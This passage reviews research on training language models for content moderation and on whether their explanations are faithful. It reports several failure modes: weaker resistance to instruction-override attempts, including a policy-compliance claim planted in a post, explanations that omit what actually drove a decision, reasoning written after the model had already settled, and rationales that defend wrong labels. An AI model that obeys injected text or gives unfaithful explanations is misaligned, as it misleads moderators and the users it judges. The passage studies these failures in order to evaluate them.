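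The match is less reassuring for the quoted words, because the voting models answer only "True" or "False" and the record doesn't show which words influenced them. A moderator can trust the note's report that two of five models voted for removal, but the quoted words are GPT-4o's guess, made after the vote. The researchers did not test whether the notes helped moderators.

MoMoE does not know which community a new comment comes from, so it cannot apply that community's rules. Earlier, Chan, Redondo García and colleagues (2023) also tried to teach models about local differences without relying on rules. In *Harmonizing Global Voices*, they trained language models on large collections of news articles to help the models understand how people in different regions use language and what they find offensive. They reported that the adapted models handled violations better by region and that annotators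 preferred their explanations. This is an early case of putting context into the training data instead of the prompt. But news coverage reflects what journalists write about a society, which may differ from how its members talk online. Retraining would also be a slow way to teach a model new slang.

### Giving the same post opposite labels

To make a model use the policy it is given, developers can train it on the same posts with different labels under different policies. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) call this "contradictory example training" in *CoPE*. Each example contains a policy, a post and a label.

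The table applies the idea to the quoted threat and to a genuine one, using three imaginary policies.

| Policy | "'I know where you live.' This is what he sent me last night." | "I know where you live", sent to another user |
|---|---|---|
| Bans threats, except those the post attributes to someone else | Allowed | Violates |
| Bans all threatening words, including quotations | Violates | Violates |
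| Bans only threats that name a violent act | Allowed | Allowed |

A model that ignores the policy gives each post the same label every time, so it can get at most four of the six cases right. This removes the reward for relying on a fixed notion of harm. A model must read the exemption to get all six right, but it could still get five by learning only how strict each policy is. It would flag both posts under the second policy and neither under the third, and would get one right under the first whether it flagged both or neither.

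CoPE's training data varies in two ways that address these shortcuts. For each of seven areas, including hate speech, threats and self-harm, the researchers wrote a moderate policy and four others that were stricter or more permissive. For some areas, they then made small changes to each policy, such as removing one protected group from a hate-speech rule, and kept the rest of the wording the same. Deleting the exemption from the first policy in the table would be a similar change, and it should reverse the label for the quoted threat but not for the genuine one.

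Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE without rules that require a reader to infer an author's intentions or check whether a claim is true, so its training left out one of the hardest parts of moderation. They could include an exemption for threats that a post "attributes to someone else", because the attribution is in the text, but they would have excluded one for threats quoted "in order to report" them.

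### Finding ambiguous wording

Contradictory labels only teach a model to read if each policy gives a clear answer. With a vague policy, the model can still do well by relying on its general sense of what is harmful. The researchers therefore developed a method for finding unclear wording, which they call "binocular labeling":

1. People write a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
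2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both versions.
3. People review the posts that received different labels, choose the label that better fits the original policy, and clarify the wording.
4. They repeat the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.

Suppose the original policy exempts posts that "attribute" a threat to someone else and the rewritten version exempts posts that "report" one. The two versions might produce different labels for "Someone said they know where you live." The writers would then have to decide whether an unnamed source is enough to qualify for the exemption.

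This saves a lot of work, because people review only the mismatches. But nobody reviews a mistake that SafetyKit makes under both versions. If it flags quoted threats whatever the wording, the labels will match, and the mistake will enter the training data as a correct answer. The researchers describe their standard as agreement between human readers, but step 4 measures agreement between two sets of labels from the same software.

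### Does the training work?

CoPE has 9 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-4o probably has. The table compares their F1 scores. Ethos is an outside dataset of hate speech, while the other tests use the researchers' own policies and labels.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 |
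| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 |

In their own tests, the researchers used posts and policy variants that were not in CoPE's training data. But they wrote those variants by the same process as the training policies, which probably gave CoPE an advantage. On Ethos, CoPE only matched GPT-4o, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma came within two points, so doing well on Ethos doesn't seem to require adapting to a new policy. The paper reports no scores for threats or drug sales, two of the seven areas.

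The researchers also did not train a comparison model on similar data without the contradictions, so the high scores could come from the contradictory labels, the clear policies, or simply more practice at moderation. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that the field had no established measure of steerability when they wrote. Measuring the flip rates that Alloula and colleagues later proposed, and checking whether each change was correct, would test Chakrabarti and colleagues' claim more directly. Independent testing is particularly important because the two lead authors work for Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, and have an interest in its success.

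Mistral's Shieldstral also learned from pairs of examples with opposite labels, but its pairs keep the text the same and change the question. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, July 2026) describes training the model on about 54 million examples, each asking a yes-or-no question about some content. For 4.4 million of them, a language model rewrote a safe text to contain one type of harm, then wrote one question about that harm and another about a related one. For example, a text about setting a house on fire while people sleep gets "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to a question about a related type of harm.

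These pairs teach a model to tell one harm from another, but not that platforms can define the same harm differently. For the quoted threat, Shieldstral's method might pair a question about threats with one about sexual harassment. CoPE's method would pair two questions about threats, one with the exemption and one without, which is closer to what happens when a platform changes its policy.

The researchers built a separate test that named and grouped harms differently. Fine-tuning on public data alone gave an F1 of 0.61 on a validation set, and adding the generated pairs raised it to 0.84. The correct answer was "yes" for about 62% of the examples in that set, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.77. Averaging the weights of several versions of the model raised the score to 0.89. On the final test, Shieldstral scored 0.91, compared with 0.94 for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

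In both sets, the "no" examples usually contain some other kind of harm. They are good for testing whether a model can tell violence from kidnapping, but they barely test whether it wrongly flags ordinary posts. This may partly explain why Shieldstral wrongly flagged so many harmless posts in the Bluesky test. The questions were also single sentences, far shorter and simpler than a full moderation policy with exceptions.

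### Teaching a model to reason from a policy

CoPE and Shieldstral answer without writing out their reasoning, whereas OpenAI trained its gpt-oss-safeguard models to reason from a supplied policy before choosing a label. The main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave each model several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the human labels under all of them.

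This score is demanding because a model that is right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot convert its results into an accuracy for a single policy. The table also shows F1 scores on two public datasets.

| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
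|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model | 52.2% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the training worked, because they compare the same model before and after it. The gain was 14 percentage points on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, but only 2 or 3 points of F1 on the public data. The training may have mainly improved how well the model reads a policy, which would help less with ordinary harms because a model can do well on those without reading closely. The internal test may also resemble the training data. These figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. OpenAI concedes that conventional classifiers can still do better.

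The extra training also made the models worse at resisting users' attempts to override the system's instructions. In OpenAI's tests, the larger model resisted 73% of these attempts, down from 78% before the training, and the smaller one resisted 51%, down from 64%. Moderation requires a related skill, because a model that reads a policy and a post together must not treat instructions in the post as part of the policy. OpenAI ran the tests in a chat setting, which it does not recommend for these models, but a platform should still check what happens when a user adds "this post complies with the policy" to a threat.

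### Rewarding good answers

Reinforcement learning is another way to train a model to reason. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, used this method at Meta on three unnamed moderation tasks.

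Their method compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer with reward Rᵢ has the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) ÷ σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

At first, the researchers rewarded little more than the correct label. The models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and were often just "true" or "false". They also appeared to contain fewer factual errors, but only because shorter explanations make fewer claims. Fine-tuning the models on written examples before rewarding them kept the explanations well formed, but the models then produced plausible reasons that supported the right label and had no basis in the policy.

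The researchers therefore gave equal weight to rewards for the correct label, the required format, a suitable length, and sound reasoning. People or another language model judge the reasoning against a rubric, a list of what a good explanation should do.

Suppose a model gives three answers to the quoted threat under a policy that allows quoted threats. One allows the post because the user is quoting a threat, one allows it because the words are not threatening, and one flags it. If only the label counts, the first two score 1 and the third scores 0, so training encourages the good reason and the bad one equally. Now suppose format, length and a rubric also count. All three answers have the right format and length, but only the first passes the rubric, so they score 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The average is 0.75, so training encourages the first, discourages the third and has no direct effect on the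 second.

On one task, adding the rubric raised the F1 of the Qwen3 8B model from 0.49 to 0.61, though the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped (0.38 to 0.60 without the rubric, 0.51 to 0.71 with it). A second model improved from 0.54 to 0.60. The rubric also has to be applied well, because a language model that mistakes a fluent explanation for a sound one would reward the fault the rubric was meant to fix.

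The clearest benefit of reinforcement learning was that it needed far fewer labels. Models trained this way on a few hundred examples often did as well as models given ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues reduced the number further by asking a model about each example six times and keeping only the examples on which its answers differed. Training on 61 of these gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set of 677. A platform can find such examples without human labels, so it could have experts label only those.

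Reinforcement learning can fail to teach a model unusual rules. If the only reward is for the correct label and all of a model's answers to an example are wrong, every answer gets the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from that example. The researchers likewise found that reinforcement learning mostly made models more consistent at giving correct answers they could already produce. On one task, the chance that a single answer was correct rose from 72% to 82%. A model that sometimes recognises the exemption for quoted threats could learn to apply it reliably, but one that never does would need examples of correct answers first. Selecting only the examples on which a model's answers differ would also leave out the rules that it always gets wrong.

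Writing out the reasoning also made the models' confidence less informative. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the matching label, so a doubtful case can look as certain as an obvious one. On one task, the researchers asked the model for a first decision, then answers to more specific questions, then a final decision. This raised the share of violations it could catch at 90% precision from 5% to 59%. A platform that wants to use confidence to identify hard cases, as Huang proposes, would need to correct for this.

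None of the three tasks tested whether a model could switch policies. The prompt included the policy throughout training, but the policy did not vary within a task as it did for CoPE. A model could have learned which label to give without using the policy, in which case it would keep applying the old rule after the platform changed the policy.

### Learning rules from similar cases

Reasoning from a written policy is difficult when the policy does not cover the problem. In *CHAIRO*, Lu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill such gaps by comparing a post with similar cases. They retrieved labelled posts that resembled each training example and taught the model to generate comparable cases itself. A second model then derived a rule from the cases. Finally, they fine-tuned the first model to write a rule, a comparison and its reasoning before giving a label.

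In one example, a post claims that discriminating against people with low exam scores is not discrimination. A model reasoning from general standards labeled the post safe because it contained no insults or incitement. CHAIRO compared the post with the claim that low scores mean low ability, derived a rule against indirect discrimination, and labeled the post unsafe.

CHAIRO's overall F1 was 89.2%, compared with 83.9% for fine-tuning on reasoning without explicit rules and 84.7% for using rules that a model wrote from single posts. A system that retrieved similar cases and derived a rule each time, without the combined training, reached 86.9%. Comparing similar cases therefore seems to help, though CHAIRO's advantage over the simpler retrieval system is a modest 2.3 points.

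The rules CHAIRO writes are not the platform's policy. If most of the cases similar to the quoted threat were genuine threats, CHAIRO might derive a rule that any statement about knowing someone's address is a threat. The explanation would cite a clear rule that nobody at the platform had approved, and CHAIRO might write a slightly different rule for the next post. It would be safer to use such rules as suggestions for the people who write the policy, who could adopt the ones that describe what moderators have been doing for good reasons and reject the rest.

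### Can training on values make a model more harmful?

A platform might also try to train a model on people's values directly, without writing rules for each case. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a risk in this approach in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*. They fine-tuned language models to answer in line with particular value profiles, which describe how much a person cares about things like power, tradition or security. They then tested how readily the models produced harmful text.

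The models fine-tuned on values were more prone to harmful output than the originals, and slightly more so than models fine-tuned on unrelated data. The researchers attribute this to the models actually acting on the values they had learned, some of which are associated with particular harms. For instance, a model that has learned to value power may be more likely to justify domination.

The study measured what models wrote when they adopted a person's values, whereas a moderation model judges what other people wrote. A policy also specifies what to do in particular cases, while a value such as security could support either removing a threat or leaving up a victim's report of one. The study therefore doesn't show that training on a written policy makes moderation decisions worse. Its finding is more relevant to a platform that fine-tunes a model to share its members' outlook and then uses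 it to write replies or explanations.

Training for moderation can still affect a model's other behaviour. OpenAI also tested how gpt-oss-safeguard responded to harmful requests in a chat, though it is not meant for that use. In eight of eleven categories, both sizes gave safe answers less often than the models they were based on. For requests about methods of self-harm, the larger model's rate of safe answers fell from 91% to 83%. A platform can largely avoid this risk by using the model only to label posts. CoPE cannot give harmful advice because it outputs only a 0 or 1, but this also prevents it from telling the woman why it removed her post.

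## Do the model's explanations report why it decided?

CoPE returns only a label, but most language models will give a reason for a decision when asked. The reason usually sounds sensible, but that is not evidence that it affected the decision. Researchers mostly test whether it did by changing the input and checking whether the model's decisions change as its reasons imply they should.

### What a rationale looks like

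Suppose a platform exempts threats that users quote in order to report them, and its model removes the woman's post anyway: "'I know where you live.' This is what he sent me last night." The platform could give her a rationale in any of four forms:

- Highlighted words: "know where you live".
- A quoted rule: "Threat: the post threatens, encourages or promotes harm to others."
- Free text written after the decision: "The post contains the statement 'I know where you live', which suggests that the speaker can find the target and is likely to cause fear. This violates the rule against threats."
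- Reasoning written before the decision: "These words are threatening. The user seems to be quoting someone, and the policy exempts threats quoted in order to report them. She does not say that she is reporting this one, so the exemption does not apply."

The free text reads well, quotes the post accurately and cites the right rule, but it omits the exception that should have decided the case. The written reasoning leads to the same wrong decision. But if it accurately records why the model decided, the policy team can see from it that the model read the exception too narrowly, and can reword the exception.

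This field adopted highlighting from sentiment research, where annotators in 2007 began marking the words that supported their labels. *HateXplain* (2020) was the first hate speech benchmark to include such highlights. It contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network, according to the survey of such datasets in *MFTCXplain* (2025).

Models usually give quoted rules and free-text explanations after the decision, as they did when Majumdar and colleagues asked them to cite Bluesky's policy. The prompt told the models to state only the justification for the conclusion and to leave out their reasoning and any alternatives they had considered. A platform that uses such a prompt can expect a defence of the decision.

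### Four tests that a rationale can pass or fail

A rationale's plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader, and its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the decision. A rationale should also agree with the policy, meaning that the rules, including their exceptions, support the decision for the reason given. Finally, a user who wants a different decision should be able to get one by fixing the problem the rationale identifies.

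The model's free-text explanation about the woman's post is plausible to anyone who hasn't read the exemption. It may also be faithful, because the model may have reacted only to the threatening words. But it conflicts with the policy, and it is useless as advice because the only change it suggests is deleting the threat she is trying to report.

If the model had instead removed the post because it treats "you" as a sign of toxicity, a habit found in Claude Haiku 5.5, and then written the same text, the rationale would be just as plausible but no longer faithful. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by reading the rationale.

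Some evaluations check only whether the rationale fits the label. *RealGuard* (2026), a system for judging chatbot conversations, tests its rationales by having another model infer the label from them. A rationale passes if the model recovers the label, so a good defence of a wrong label passes too. In one failure the paper reports, the system judged a harmful response to be safe and gave a rationale stating that the response contained nothing harmful.

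Inconsistency can reveal that a model's explanation is unreliable, without any special test. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded the reasons models gave for refusing to handle certain content. The models cited the content's length, content policies, misinformation and legal risk, but applied these reasons unevenly to similar material. The researchers therefore did not assume that the stated reasons were the real ones.

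### Measuring highlighted words

Researchers usually measure the plausibility of a model's highlighted words by their overlap with the words that people highlighted, expressed as an F1 score. This assumes that people agree on which words matter. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports that agreement among HateXplain's three annotators was only 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights, on a scale like kappa's. A model can therefore lose points for choosing words that one of the annotators also chose.

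The labels have problems as well. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model whose predictions differed from HateXplain's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and found problems with 335 of the labels, such as "normal" posts that insulted a group. They didn't review the other posts, so the review doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset, but those 335 posts alone are 17% of the test set.

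Faithfulness needs a different measure, because people's highlights don't show what influenced the model. Two common measures are based on removing words and checking the model's confidence. Let P(x) be the probability the model assigns to its chosen label for post x, P(x \ r) the probability of that label after removing the highlighted words r, and P(r) its probability when only those words remain.

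Comprehensiveness = P(x) − P(x \ r)

Sufficiency = P(x) − P(r)

Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much confidence it loses when it sees only those words, so lower is better.

Suppose a model gives the woman's post a 0.90 probability of violating the policy. Without "know where you live" the probability is 0.15, and with only those words it is 0.88. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, so the highlight is faithful. If the system had highlighted "last night" instead, the probabilities might be 0.89 without those words and 0.05 with only them, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.01 and a sufficiency of 0.85.

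The good scores also show what is wrong with the decision. The model is almost as confident about the threat alone as about the whole post, so the words "This is what he sent me" hardly affected its decision. A faithful explanation of a bad decision can be very useful to the people who maintain the system.

But removing words creates text that nobody would write. Deleting the highlighted words from this post leaves "'I.' This is what he sent me last night." The model may become less confident because a threat is missing or because the sentence is broken, and the score doesn't show which. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues note in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that unnatural input can even make a language model refuse to answer. They also cite research in which models kept predicting a text's sentiment after every word expressing sentiment had been removed.

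Both measures also work poorly when words depend on each other. "He sent me" matters in this post only because a threat comes before it. If a model correctly allowed the post, those words would be the reason, but showing the model only those words would reveal nothing about the exemption.

### Highlights in current hate speech detection

Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, used these measures on hate speech in Telugu, Hindi and English. Three annotators per language labelled the words that made a post hateful, in a total of about 17,000 posts. The researchers trained a classifier to attend first to those words, and then to the words that most affected its own output. They found the second set by comparing the classifier's output for the whole post with its output for fragments of one to three words. The final highlight combines the classifier's most important words with words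 chosen by Llama 3.1.

| Language | Average words per post | Accuracy | Overlap with human highlights (F1) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 6.5 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Hindi | 18.8 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| English | 19.2 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.05 |

Training on human highlights seems to have helped. The researchers compared two underlying classifiers with and without this training in all three languages, using the same standard method to extract highlights. The training raised both accuracy and comprehensiveness in all six comparisons.

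Good faithfulness scores are easier to achieve in some languages than in others. The researchers used the top five words as the highlight. The average Telugu post has six or seven words, so the highlight contains most of the post and a good sufficiency score means little. In Hindi, where posts are about three times as long, five words were often not enough to support the decision.

Adding Llama's words raises another problem, because Llama was not involved in the classifier's decision. Any word that comes only from Llama is a guess about what should have mattered. The words quoted in MoMoE's notes to moderators have the same problem.

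Llama's results on Hindi show that plausible highlights are weak evidence of good decisions. When the researchers prompted Llama to do the whole task, its highlights overlapped with people's about as well as the full system's did (0.43 for both), but only 52% of its labels were correct. Labelling every post "not hate" would have been correct about 66% of the time if the test posts had the same mix of labels as the full dataset.

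Rehman and colleagues could not calculate comprehensiveness or sufficiency for Llama, GPT-4o or Mistral, because the prompted models returned no probabilities. A platform that buys access to such a model may have the same problem and need a test that uses only the model's answers.

### Changing one fact at a time

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed such a test. They edit facts instead of deleting words, which keeps the text natural, and ask the model the same question many times. The method has four steps:

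1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a person's age, gender or job.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
3. The researchers measure how much the model's answers change. This is the concept's effect.
4. They measure how often the model's explanations credit the concept with influencing the answer, and compare this with the effect.

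The effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Das Antar and colleagues also used. Here, p is the model's answers after the edit and q is its answers before it. If there are several possible edits, the researchers average their effects. Faithfulness is the correlation, across all the concepts in a question, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations credit it. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and negative if the model tends to credit the concepts that matter least.

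The table applies this to the woman's post with invented numbers. The model removes the original in 80% of runs.

| Concept and edit | Removed after the edit | Effect | Explanations that credit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat: "I know where you live" becomes "I know what you like" | 20% | 0.83 | 100% |
| The speaker: "he sent me" becomes "I sent him" | 80% | 0 | 90% |
| The sender's gender: "he" becomes "she" | 50% | 0.22 | 0% |

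The correlation is 0.35. The model's explanations nearly always cite who was speaking as a factor, although this made no difference to its decisions. They never mention gender, which did affect the decisions. A user who read the explanations would think that the model had checked whether the exemption covered her and found that it didn't.

Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. They collected 50 answers to each version of a question and used a statistical model that pools information across questions. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals.

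| Model | Faithfulness, social bias | Faithfulness, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models, but the individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which was incompetent. All three models nearly always declined to choose, and the GPT models explained that the behaviour was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, the behaviour was just as ambiguous, but both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. They had apparently declined to choose before because the question mentioned wealth, but they left this out of their explanations.

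This pattern is especially worrying in moderation, where a model might react to the mere mention of a religion or a slur and then explain its decision by the post's tone. However, Matton and colleagues did not test moderation, and the three models they tested are now old. The second language model sometimes made mistakes in its edits, and the method can fail when concepts are linked. In the woman's post, for instance, changing who sent the message also changes whether the post is a report.

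Rastogi ran a similar test of a single claim in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026). He had small open models choose between candidates with short profiles and name a fact that a rejected profile lacked. He then added a sentence stating that fact and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

In his main comparison, on three models with four candidates each, adding the missing fact led the models to switch to the candidate more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did. Adding the fact had no clear advantage when he repeated this with three other models, or with six candidates instead of four. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing. A platform could catch such errors by checking the post. For example, if a model removes the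 woman's post because "nothing indicates that this is a quotation", the words "he sent me" show that this reason is false.

### Can a reader predict the next decision?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a different test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and reached a more favourable conclusion. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. They showed five other language models a question and the tested model's answer, then had each predict the tested model's answer to a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without.

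They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of a predictor's mistakes that explanations eliminate. If explanations raise its accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

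Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

These results don't contradict those of Matton and colleagues, because an explanation can help on average and still leave out something important. But Mayne and colleagues disagree with them about method, arguing that changing one concept at a time misses combinations of facts, and that artificial edits to medical records can produce records that make no medical sense. They instead used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. In predicting income, changes in education made a misleading explanation about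 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race and age made almost no difference. Hidden social bias was therefore not the main cause of misleading explanations on that task.

Nobody in the study moderated posts, but a platform could run an equivalent test by showing moderators the model's decision on one quoted threat and asking them to predict its decision on another, with and without its explanation.

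### Is reasoning written before the decision more reliable?

Reasoning written before the decision may have influenced it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt to the answer only through the written reasoning.

Models' explanations often omit something that influenced the answer. In a common experiment, researchers put a hint in the prompt and look for cases where it changes the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. A moderation prompt may contain many potential hints, such as the number of users who reported the post. If that number changed the decision about the woman's post, a moderator who read the model's reasoning might see only a discussion of the exemption.

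A model may also reach its decision well before it finishes writing out its reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine open-weight models to estimate when each settled on an answer. This timing often didn't match the written reasoning, most commonly because the model had already settled but kept writing as if it were still deciding. The study tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on reasoning benchmarks, so the results may not hold for larger models or moderation tasks.

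Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model can't do the task without it, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). If this holds for moderation, the reasoning will be least informative for obvious insults, which a model can recognise immediately, and more informative for posts that require it to work through several exceptions, which are the posts for which a platform most needs a reason. The tests by Mayne and colleagues also found that written reasoning helped to predict later answers, so it contains some information about how the model decides.

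Training might improve faithfulness. *Position* (2026) proposes building new inputs from the factors that a model identifies as decisive in its reasoning, and training the model until its decisions on those inputs match what its reasoning implies. For example, a model that removed the woman's post because "she does not say that she is reporting this" would have to allow the same post with "I'm reporting this" added. This requirement is stricter than the rubric used at Meta, which scored whether the reasoning was sound but not whether the model relied on it.

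### Should anyone trust self-explanations?

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) distinguishes between predicting a decision, writing a plausible reason for it, and explaining it, which requires identifying what actually produced it. Wang argues that most evidence shows only that language models can do the first two. The paper is about models that explain people's decisions, but the argument extends naturally to a model's explanations of its own.

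He proposes testing an explanation against weaker alternatives, such as a "narrator" that receives the decision and makes up a reason. In moderation, a second model could receive the woman's post, the policy and the word "violates", and write a rationale. If evaluators rated that rationale as highly as the deciding model's own, their ratings would measure how well a model defends a decision.

Mayne and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind, using explanations from other models that had given the same answers as the tested model. The tested model's own explanations were better for predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the same training may have shaped both a model's decisions and its opinions about what matters, in which case it could describe its general tendencies without access to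 how it made a particular decision. Its explanations would still help a moderator predict the model, but they would give the woman less assurance about her own case.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models have access to how they reached a decision. They argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as any other text, with no record of how it reached its prediction. They also argue that asking for an explanation can change the decision, and that existing tests of faithfulness are unreliable because trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's answer. Mayne and colleagues avoid the problem of artificial text by using real records, but their method is still sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt.

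Herrewijnen and colleagues would therefore also judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. A moderator could treat a rationale as an argument to check, without assuming that it describes the model's reasoning. If the rationale is that the exemption doesn't apply, she can read the exemption and decide for herself. Herrewijnen and colleagues call this test a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", because acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe. A user who edits her post to fix a problem that played no part in the model's decision will probably see it removed again.

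### A true reason can still be bad advice

An explanation can fail the user even when it is faithful and agrees with the policy. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Their assets are above the limit and they own a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies them. Gemma 4 correctly explained that their assets were too high, but if they reduced their assets and applied again, the agency would still reject them because of the home.

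He calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision. Let x be the rejected request, D the rules that decide it, and Δ the cited facts that the person can change without asking for something else. The explanation is recourse-valid if D(y) = allow for some request y that differs from x only in Δ. When there are several independent grounds for rejection, the explanation has to cite something from each.

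He tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules taken from software access controls and US benefit programmes. In six of the seven, when several grounds for rejection applied, citing just one of them almost never gave the person a way to succeed. The share of recourse-valid explanations in such cases depended heavily on the model:

| Models | Recourse-valid explanations |
|---|---|
| Open, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |
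| Open, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| Frontier, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |

The frontier models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent grounds. Even recourse-valid explanations may not state a change that works. When 13 of the models addressed the applicant directly, their advice, taken literally, worked in only 8% to 56% of cases.

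In cases with several grounds, checking whether the stated reason was true separated useful explanations from useless ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). Asking another language model whether the reasons were correct worked little better. Asking GPT-6 Luna whether acting on the explanation would succeed worked very well (AUROC 0.97), though a weaker judge reached only 0.67.

The simplest remedy was to ask the models for every rule that caused the rejection. This raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in each of the 14 open models that had started below 90%. The explanations became longer and often included irrelevant facts. Listing every rule can also help people evade the rules, which is a bigger concern for a platform that deals with spammers than for a housing agency.

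The woman could face the same problem. Suppose the policy also bans sharing private messages without permission, as Bluesky's guidelines do. If the platform mentions only the threat rule, she might add "I'm reporting this" and post again, and the model might then remove the post for quoting a private message. Moderation rules require more judgement than an asset limit, so a platform can't work out every successful change in advance. But it can make the change its explanation suggests and run the model on the edited post before sending her the advice.

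### Does everyone get the same explanation?

Two users could receive the same decision but very different explanations. One might learn that her post "quotes a threat without making clear that it is a report", and another only that his "violates our rules". In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Veldanda tested for such differences with 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's name or another sign of their gender, race, age or religion. The prompt stated the decision, and five models had to justify it.

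The explanations differed on all eight measures, including length, tone, certainty and reading level. But these figures don't show which person got the longer or warmer explanation, and some difference was almost certain because even two equally good explanations will rarely have exactly the same length. Comparing the explanations for two names from the same group would show how much of the difference was due to chance variation in wording.

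Differences in a consistent direction are better evidence of unfairness, and there were few. Veldanda reports 25 such differences, of which four were statistically significant at the 5% level; chance alone would produce about one. Explanations for Muslims contained fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians in 62% of pairs, based on only eight scenarios. On average, women received explanations 17 words longer than men did.

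The choice of model mattered more. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words with Qwen3 32B and 13 with Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Telling it to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or style.

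Veldanda also tried to measure whether explanations were equally faithful for each group. He asked the model to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario and compared the two texts:

Faithfulness proxy = 1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations

Cosine similarity is close to 1 when a text-comparison model represents two passages as having nearly the same meaning. If the explanations for removing and for keeping a post have a similarity of 0.9, the proxy is 0.1, which suggests that the moderation model writes nearly the same explanation whatever the decision.

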